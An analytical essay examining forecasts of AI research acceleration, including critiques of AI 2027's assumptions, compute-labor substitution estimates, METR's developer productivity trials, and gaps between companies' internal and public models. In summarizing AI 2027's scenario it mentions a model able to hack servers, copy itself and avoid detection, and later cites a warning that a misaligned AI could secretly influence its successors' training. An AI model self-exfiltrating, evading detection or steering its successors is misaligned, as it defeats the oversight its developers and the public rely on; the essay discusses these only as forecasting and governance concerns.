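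This is another form of the dispute about *r*, the returns to research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the step from median researcher to SAR makes research about five times as fast. If 50 percent more research achieves that, *r* is about 4. They acknowledged that Davidson's newer estimate was 1.2. With that value, their formula gives about 520 years of human work for the second gap, or eight years of calendar time at the same multipliers. The comparison is rough because the two estimates of *r* don't measure quite the same thing, but changing this assumption can lengthen the forecast from months to years.

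Kokotajlo and Lifland defended the higher value of *r* by arguing that the usual estimates miss some algorithmic progress. Those estimates measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result, which leaves out anything the old algorithm could not have done with any amount of compute. In their chess analogy, Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best engines. Davidson had already doubled *r* to allow for such gains, but they thought that was too little. They are probably right that the usual estimates are too low, but they had no measurement showing that *r* should be as high as 4.

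They guessed that the third gap, to superintelligence, was 1.5 times the distance from SAR to SIAR, and applied the same kind of formula. This gave an 80 percent range of 2.4 years to a million years. They thought the upper end was probably too high, but it shows how fast small differences in the assumptions compound.

### The multipliers

The multipliers rest on small surveys and a good deal of judgment:

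| Multiplier | Data | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SC: 5x | None | Estimates of five separate effects |
| SAR: 25x | Small surveys of AI researchers | Large adjustments to their answers |
| SIAR: 250x | One survey question with eight answers | That the same gain repeats above the human range |
| ASI: 2,000x | None beyond the SIAR estimate | How much the gains shrink |

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder (SC) makes coding about 100 times as fast. Research would speed up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still decide what to try. The main gain would come from letting the most important project use all the chips. Today a single team would leave chips idle while it wrote code, so the company spreads them across several projects. With almost instant coding, one team could use them nonstop, which they thought would make research 1.5 to 3 times as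 fast. They also included smaller gains from running smaller experiments, catching bugs earlier and testing more variables at once, and lowered the estimate slightly because identical AIs share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8x, which they rounded down to 5x and called "just a guess".

The same method gave 417x for a SAR, which AI 2027 rejected as intuitively too high. It preferred two other methods, which gave 26x and 24x. Rejecting the 417x result should also lower confidence in the 5x estimate, since both came from the same method.

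The first is a hypothetical in which everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times as fast with the same number of chips, so each person has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that research with a tenth of the compute would go 60 percent as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because researchers at leading companies use more compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth. (They made a minor slip here, since their formula gives 26 percent.) Working 30 times as fast at 22 percent efficiency gives an overall speedup of about 7x.

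They then guessed that 30 times as many workers would triple progress. To estimate the value of making everyone as good as the best researcher, they asked eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, to compare a company of top researchers with one of median researchers. The median answer was 6.25x. A real company already employs some top researchers, so they took the square root, 2.5x. They then reduced the total to 26x to account for lack of diversity.

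The other method started from an earlier survey that asked five current and former AI company employees about a very similar situation. Their answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied it by the same 2.5x for quality. They called the agreement between the two methods surprising. It is weaker support than it appears, because both methods include a factor from the same eight people.

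The later milestones depend even more on those eight people's estimates. Counting only research taste, they thought a company of top researchers would make progress 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the SAR's 25x by 3.25 twice and rounded the result to 250x. For superintelligence, they assumed a further eightfold gain.

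Kokotajlo and Lifland also used research taste to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. According to the objection, if 10 percent of researchers' time goes to something AI can't accelerate, research can never go more than ten times as fast. They replied that an AI with better taste needs fewer experiments to make the same discovery, so the duration of each step doesn't set a ceiling. The logic is sound, but it helps only if taste can rise far above the human level. They thought taste alone could eventually make progress at least 1,000 times as fast. Their main reason was that the best researchers are so far ahead of the median ones that people don't seem to be near a limit, but no one had tested this above the human range.

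Critics soon attacked the assumption that better research could make up for scarce experiment compute. In December 2025, AI 2027 added a disclaimer that its takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and argued that any takeoff forecast would have to, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### OpenBrain's internal and public models

The gap between internal and public models is small at first. OpenBrain develops Agent-1 internally in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after several competing models have caught up with Agent-0, OpenBrain's previous public model. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-1.

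The gap between internal and public capabilities opens in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. The company mainly wants to use the model for its own research. Further training is also still improving it quickly, so OpenBrain sees little reason to stop and prepare a product. The official reason is safety, because the company's tests suggest that Agent-2 could hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know everything the model can do.

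In AI 2027, safety researchers have long warned that using powerful models internally to speed up AI research is dangerous in itself. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason to keep the public uninformed, but continues to use the models this way. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to test models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see the internal models.

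In the compute forecast, Dean projects that the share of compute serving customers will fall from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent at the end of 2027, while the share for internal work other than the main training runs will rise from 25 to 63 percent. Experiments, which are part of that internal work, rise from 4 to 35 percent of all compute. Customers still get far more compute than before because the total grows so much, but withholding a model from them would free chips for research.

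Agent-3 and Agent-4 also stay internal. Agent-3 arrives in March 2027, and by June it makes OpenBrain's software progress ten times as fast. OpenBrain's public models are still versions of Agent-1, which could at most double the speed of that progress. In July, OpenBrain's American rivals release models almost as good as the coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releasing Agent-3-mini. This model is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but it is still better than OpenBrain's typical employee.

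OpenBrain also waited to release Agent-1 until rivals had caught up with its public model. In the scenario, competition therefore affects what the public gets, and when, more than safety testing does. AI 2027 puts rivals 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, so a company with a bigger lead could presumably wait longer.

In the scenario, the Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. But progress is so fast by then that two months still make a large difference. AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster.

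In the race ending, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The public gets Agent-3-mini after four of them.

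## 2025: The dispute over computing power and the first trial of AI help

Some critics thought AI 2027 lacked a sound method for predicting when a superhuman coder would arrive. Others doubted that such a coder would speed up research much, because even a company with unlimited programmers would have a limited number of chips.

### The forecasting method

AI 2027 used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time horizon trend. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", started from the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for each difference between those tasks and real work at an AI company.

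Such a list contains only the gaps someone has thought of. Critics objected that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so new gaps keep turning up once AI has closed the old ones. They also noticed that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. A forecaster on the project replied that a superhuman coder hardly needs that ability and that AI already has some of it. The forecaster admitted that people had once expected a chess champion to need general intelligence, but thought the limits of earlier tests had been easier to see. The reply about new ideas deals with the missing item, but nobody can estimate how long an unnoticed gap will take to close.

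The time horizon method drew a long critique from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The project's simulations used slightly different numbers from the story. The horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months. In the accelerating version, each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

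4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and its median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The accelerating curve also reduces how much disagreements about the required horizon change the forecast date. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need 10 years, or 80 times as much. Getting from the first threshold to the second takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, but only about 8 months on the accelerating curve. titotal complained that the project had given no good reason for the 10 percent figure and had not varied it in the simulations, although few other inputs mattered as much. Many other accelerating curves fit the same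 data and give different dates.

One of the project's arguments for acceleration was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it was shrinking. According to rumor, OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training run, while xAI released Grok 3 after only one month. But a shrinking delay is evidence against acceleration, because it makes release dates exaggerate the speed of progress. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart, and progress looks a third faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

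The AI Futures Project answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Correcting the model moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

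The project kept the accelerating curve, however, and thought it should have given the curve more than the original 45 percent weight. It had already argued that each further doubling requires less new skill. It added that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never produce.

If AI ever gets that far, the trend has to bend upward at some point. But the argument doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date of the superhuman coder depends on both. The project fell back on the argument that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

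In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt (2025) made a similar complaint about the takeoff forecast. He suspected the four probabilities behind the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher were close to 25 percent only because there were four options and the forecasters knew too little to favor any of them. He is right that the calculation adds precision without adding evidence. But his objection doesn't favor a slow takeoff, since he says this step might take no time or centuries.

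### How far labor can replace compute

The objection about chips would apply even if AI 2027 correctly predicted when its coder would arrive. When the supply of chips is fixed, the research speedup from extra labor depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which measures how easily labor and chips can replace each other.

Economists often describe this with a formula in which *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labor and *F* is the resulting research effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, then

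*F* = (½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*.

Let a company start with one unit of each and keep its compute fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and ten times as much labor gives 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8 times as much research effort. The formula gives these results for other values of *σ*:

| *σ* | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
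| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | No ceiling |

If *σ* is below 1, labor and compute are complements and scarce compute caps research effort, while if *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes and extra labor can make up for missing compute. Cotra's square-root rule corresponds to a *σ* of exactly 1.

A ceiling doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the ceiling can be high. At an elasticity of 0.83, research could in principle go 32 times as fast, which is more than the 25x that AI 2027 assumed for a superhuman AI researcher. But a company would need about three million times its original labor to reach 25x. Better research taste, which AI 2027 offered as a way around such limits, would act like additional compute in the formula and so raise the ceiling too.

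Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion driven by software alone in each case. If *σ* is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and *r*, the returns to research effort, must be above 1. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, *r* must be above 2, because extra labor then has only half the effect. If *σ* is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They found that implausible because an unchanged human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI.

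### Two estimates with opposite answers

Outsiders can't directly observe how AI companies substitute computing power for researchers, so Whitfill and Wu inferred *σ* from how much of each the companies bought as prices changed. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies raised their compute per employee by a larger percentage than the relative price changed in response, the two inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

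When they measured compute by the number of operations, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes labor a good substitute for compute. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

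A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. Purchases rose by a much larger factor than the price fell, so labor and compute look like substitutes, with a *σ* of 2. But suppose the company's best model also takes 100 times as much compute to train as before. A full-size experiment now costs 10 times as much relative to a researcher, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher, which implies a *σ* of zero.

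How much compute matters depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, good researchers can design many small tests, and compute matters less. If some ideas work only in large models, testing each of them takes a lot of compute, and more with every generation of models.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would hardly change. But they warn that if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI put 90 percent of its 2024 research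 and development compute into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs, so even the 2024 ratio is in doubt.

The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They say all their robustness tests give similar results, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although it is too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

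Some independent evidence suggests that full-size experiments matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, a company that automates its research but can't get more chips may find algorithms it can't use. The paper also gives a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies have been building ever larger models and so had good reason to look for algorithms that suit them. If chips were scarce, they might look for other kinds.

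Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, had already allowed for scarce compute in its median *r* of 1.2. For progress to accelerate, this adjusted *r* therefore needs to exceed 1, not 2. The median is above 1, but the lower part of Forethought's range is not.

Another reply is that the supply of chips won't stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result in the model as long as automation spreads fast enough. This is a serious answer to the claim that scarce compute makes an explosion impossible, but it gives less support to AI 2027, in which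 the whole takeoff takes nine months, too little time for new factories to make much difference.

### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried a calculation that doesn't need *σ*. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI can speed up research without meeting this condition, but the research would then slow down again if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

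They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year in the data they used, so they set this to 1.
2. The second is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They had almost no direct evidence for it.
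3. The third is how much ECI rises with software efficiency. They put this at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The product exceeds 1 if the second quantity is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Doubling software efficiency would add 4.5 points. At 15 percent per point, that would be just enough to double research effort, and the next doubling would take no longer than the last.

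To see how close the companies were, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no measurable help, and for the newer one they used the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's survey of its own staff. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so they concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

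They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6x, the gain would be about 3 percent per point. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier models did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5x a year, for small models, to 10x. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six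 months.

Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's co-authors, called the calculation "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is best read as a method that AI companies could apply with better data. The companies know how they divide spending among researchers, experiments and AI labor. They could also randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and compute to see which shortage slows their work more.

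### Adoption and testing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that after a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work before it has much effect. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for instance, has to test it on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors. Smarter software doesn't shorten most of these steps much, so they expected the transformation to take decades.

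Slow adoption fits what businesses report. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

A takeoff inside an AI company could happen anyway, because a company that uses its models for its own research doesn't first have to persuade a hospital to adopt them or a regulator to approve them. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion by separating skills that improve algorithms from skills that raise economic output. In their model, only the first kind affects whether software progress accelerates. AI could improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check while most of the economy changes slowly.

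But AI companies still need money and electricity. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue grows slowly, and so does the budget for chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. The harder it is to replace compute with labor, the more such delays would slow research too.

The need to test ideas can also slow research. AI helps most where results are quick to check, such as whether a change to code makes it run faster. It should help less with new model architectures, because testing one may take a large training run. Suppose training costs consist of two equal parts, and AI can reduce only one. Even if AI eliminates that part, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI progress to include several.

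### METR's trial with experienced developers

These arguments all depend on how much AI helps the people who use it. Until 2025, most of the evidence came from asking those users. METR ran a randomized trial and published the results in July 2025.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, which they chose from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The tasks with AI should therefore have been about as hard on average as those without it, so a difference in working time would show the effect of AI.

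The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to make them faster, and Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that they believed it was doing so.

The slowdown applies to a particular group using the tools of February to June 2025. People who know a large project well have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't. The interval also extends almost to zero. But the gap between belief and measurement has persisted with later tools. If skilled people can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower, their survey estimates of a twofold or fourfold gain are weak evidence of its size. This affects AI company surveys and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which depends on one.

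### The follow-up

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026:

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
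| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates suggest that AI now saved time, but both of the later intervals include zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) combined the two groups and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 25 percent for the developer who gained the most. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks for which the developers had predicted a large benefit, so their expectations had some predictive value.

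METR considered its data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

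Withholding tasks in this way can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 15 percent of the total time, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, but how much larger can't be determined from them.

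Better tools also made task times harder to measure. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. That judgment is reasonable given the developers' interviews, but the measured times alone don't establish it.

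Neither trial measured AI research. The developers were maintaining open-source software, which resembles the coding part of a researcher's job but doesn't involve choosing experiments, waiting for chips or interpreting results. An 18 percent time saving would make a programmer about 1.22 times as productive. If all research labor gained as much, software would improve about 1.1 times as fast by the square-root rule. With software supplying half of progress, AI capabilities would improve about 1.05 times as fast. AI could have become clearly useful to programmers by the end of 2025 while barely changing the pace of AI progress.

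## To the end of 2025: How far internal models ran ahead of public ones

The developers in METR's trials used tools that anyone could buy. Staff at AI companies had newer models, so AI may have helped them more than the trials suggest. Companies rarely publish the dates that would show how far ahead those models were, but four cases from 2022 to 2025 allow rough estimates.

### GPT-4 and the three starting points

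A release delay ends when the public gets the model. It can start on any of three dates:

- the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text
- the first internal use, when staff begin giving the model real work
- the completion of a finished and tested model that the company could release

The first date shows how early staff could know roughly how good the next model would be. The second matters most for takeoff speed, because a model can't speed up research before researchers use it. The third shows how long a company holds back a model it could sell.

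OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model "finished training in August of 2022". This presumably means pretraining, since OpenAI kept adjusting the model until launch. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts that August to test early versions, and ran its own attacks on the launch version on March 10, 2023.

| Starting point | Date for GPT-4 | Delay |
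|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | August 2022 | About 7 months |
| First internal use | Unknown, but testing began around August 2022 | At most about 7 months |
| Finished and tested model | March 10, 2023 | 4 days |

The four-day figure is too low. OpenAI had already tested several similar versions, so a nearly finished GPT-4 probably existed some weeks earlier. The seven-month figure is too high, because the August model was weaker than the public one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

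*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes counting a model as internally deployed only when it does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure. A model that exists inside the company but does no such work would be "unreleased". GPT-4 was unreleased from August 2022, but OpenAI has not published the date when its researchers began to rely on it for work rather than just test it.

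Much of the delay was deliberate. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it worried that a launch would make other companies race. It had recruited forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race.

### o1 and a secret method

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics and some other tasks. It released a preview in September 2024. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), by Buck and Anders of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI had kept the advance secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed.

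That date doesn't match any of the three starting points. It shows that OpenAI was working on the method by then, but not that it had a model its staff could use. The ten months therefore measure how long outsiders lacked an important piece of information, and o1 may have existed for much less of that time.

The secret still mattered for forecasting, because someone who knew every public model in early 2024 could have missed where much of the next year's progress would come from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that companies were spending so little on this kind of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

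### When Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In the same essay, from January 2025, Amodei wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which means roughly late January to late April 2024. He didn't specify whether he meant the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024 or the one it released that October. The delay between training and release would be two to five months for the June version and six to nine months for the October one.

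The June version seems more likely, because elsewhere in the essay Amodei puts Sonnet's release 15 months after GPT-4's. He may also have been describing how long the training lasted, in which case it ended in late April, two months before release. Simon Willison noticed that the model gives April 2024 as its training data cutoff. Models are sometimes wrong about this, but if the date is correct, pretraining can't have finished much earlier. My best estimate for the June version is therefore two months, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it.

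Comparing release dates understates the lead of a company that waits to release its models. Amodei used training dates to estimate how far behind the Chinese company DeepSeek was. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in November and December 2024 and released it almost immediately. He put V3 7 to 10 months behind comparable American models, although it was released only about six months after Sonnet.

### The mathematics model of July 2025

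On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the researchers' statements. The model had the same time limits as the contestants and no tools or internet access. Three former medalists graded each proof, and the model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. About one in ten contestants won gold that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

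OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, but said it would not release anything this good at mathematics for several months. Noam Brown, who worked on the model, wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but this result surprised even many of his colleagues. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team had started the project only a few months before the contest. The public therefore learned of the result almost as soon as most of OpenAI did, but could not use the model.

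It is harder to say when public models caught up. An OpenAI researcher later promised a "much better version" of the model within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. In December, nearly five months after the contest, OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) called GPT-5.2 the company's strongest model yet for mathematics and science, but that description alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could match the July model's proofs.

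The case also shows a lead in one skill, which does not necessarily mean an equal lead in AI research. The experimental model worked on problems for hours, and writing contest proofs has little in common with running experiments on a shared supply of chips.

### How long nearly finished models waited

The date when outside testers get access to a model is another clue, because some version of the model must exist by then. miclchen compiled these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from company and evaluator reports, using AI for the research and checking only some of the entries by hand.

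| Model | First dated outside access | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |

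The GPT-4o testers saw versions from different stages of training, so the finished model was probably released less than ten weeks after it was completed. The other figures could be too short, since staff may have used a model for months before any outsider saw it. Still, the short windows fit the view that companies in 2025 were releasing models soon after finishing them.

### Why competition shortens delays

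Buck and Anders think competition explains this. OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because nobody else had anything as good. By 2025 several companies had similar models, and even downloadable ones trailed the best by only about three months on Epoch AI's index. If a company waited seven months, its unreleased model could end up not being worth much.

They estimate that having an AI company's private information is about as useful for safety work as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company employees they asked gave a similar median. Much of the value comes from knowing how companies train models to behave well, and they doubt that staff learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders, so the figure doesn't measure how old internal models are. The baseline is a well-connected researcher who hears industry rumors, so most people would be further behind.

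Some replies to the post suggest the estimate is too low. One commenter wrote that employees may work on an idea years before their company knows it will succeed, and that companies have kept many trade secrets. Most such ideas never work, so knowing about them is worth less than knowing about a finished model, though o1 is an example of one that did work.

### Why a leader might wait longer

Buck and Anders expect the trend to reverse if using AI for research lets one company pull clearly ahead. That company would lose little by delaying the release of its best model, and could keep the model's research help for itself. In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 for much the same reason.

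In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue that the incentive to keep a model internal grows with its skill. Selling a weak coding assistant brings in money and helps rivals only a little, but selling an automated researcher could help them catch up. They note that Google had already trained a coding assistant on its own data that only its engineers could use.

Many researchers expect companies to follow this incentive. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on those models' outputs (distillation). Releasing a large model would let rivals distill it too. If he is right, a company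 could release a new model every month while the gap between its internal and public models kept growing.

Companies also have security reasons to delay release. Internal models are the first to acquire dangerous skills, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. Delaney and Acharya suggest letting defenders use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before its release. In 2026, companies withheld some of their strongest models because of such concerns.

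Faster research would widen the gap in capability even if the delay before public release stayed the same. Competition can offset this only by shortening delays further, and the minimum time needed for testing limits how short they can get.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because competition shortens release delays while rivals are close, and a company benefits from secrecy once it is well ahead. They mainly disagree about whether using AI for research will turn a small lead into a large one. If several companies automate their research at about the same time, each will still have rivals to worry about. The evidence up to 2025 comes entirely from a period when the leaders were close or AI contributed little to research, so it doesn't show what a company with a large lead would do.

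The usual safety tests would not reveal such a change either. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that companies' safety policies focused on testing before public release, which may come long after internal use begins. Apollo Research, another evaluator, warned in a 2025 report that, without outsiders noticing, a misaligned AI could influence the research that produces its successors, or a company could gather great power. These are reasons to care about the gap, not evidence that it was growing.

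### How the gap misleads forecasters

A forecaster who sees only public models sees the companies' progress with a delay. If the delay is constant, the public curve has the same shape as the internal one but is shifted later. With a four-month delay, a milestone that the public trend puts in December would arrive inside the company in August. If progress is steady, the forecaster's estimate of its speed would still be correct.

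A changing delay distorts the speed too. If it grows by three months over a year, the models released during those twelve months represent only nine months of internal progress. In general,

public growth = internal growth × (1 − months of added delay ÷ 12),

where both growth rates are per year and internal progress is steady. With scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the formula gives:

| Internal growth per year | Change in delay over the year | Public growth per year |
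|---|---|---|
| 15 points | None | 15 points |
| 15 points | 3 months shorter | 18.75 points |
| 15 points | 3 months longer | 11.25 points |
| 20 points | 3 months longer | 15 points |
| 30 points | 6 months longer | 15 points |

In the last two rows, progress inside the company speeds up by a third or doubles, but the public trend looks the same as in the first row. The second row shows the opposite error, in which shorter delays look like faster progress.

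Correcting for this requires measuring every model's delay from the same starting point. Suppose a forecaster counts GPT-4's delay from the end of pretraining, which gives seven months, but GPT-5's from METR's first access, which gives one month. The releases were 29 months apart, so the models would seem to be separated by 35 months of work, and the public trend would seem to overstate the pace of progress by about a fifth. But if GPT-5's pretraining also ended seven months before its release, the delays are equal and the trend needs no correction.

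A single release can also be a misleading sign of how fast AI is progressing. After OpenAI's announcement about the mathematics model, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that GPT-5 might be well behind what the company had internally. If so, a disappointing GPT-5 would be weaker evidence of a slowdown than it appeared, though it would still be some evidence about the methods OpenAI used to build it.

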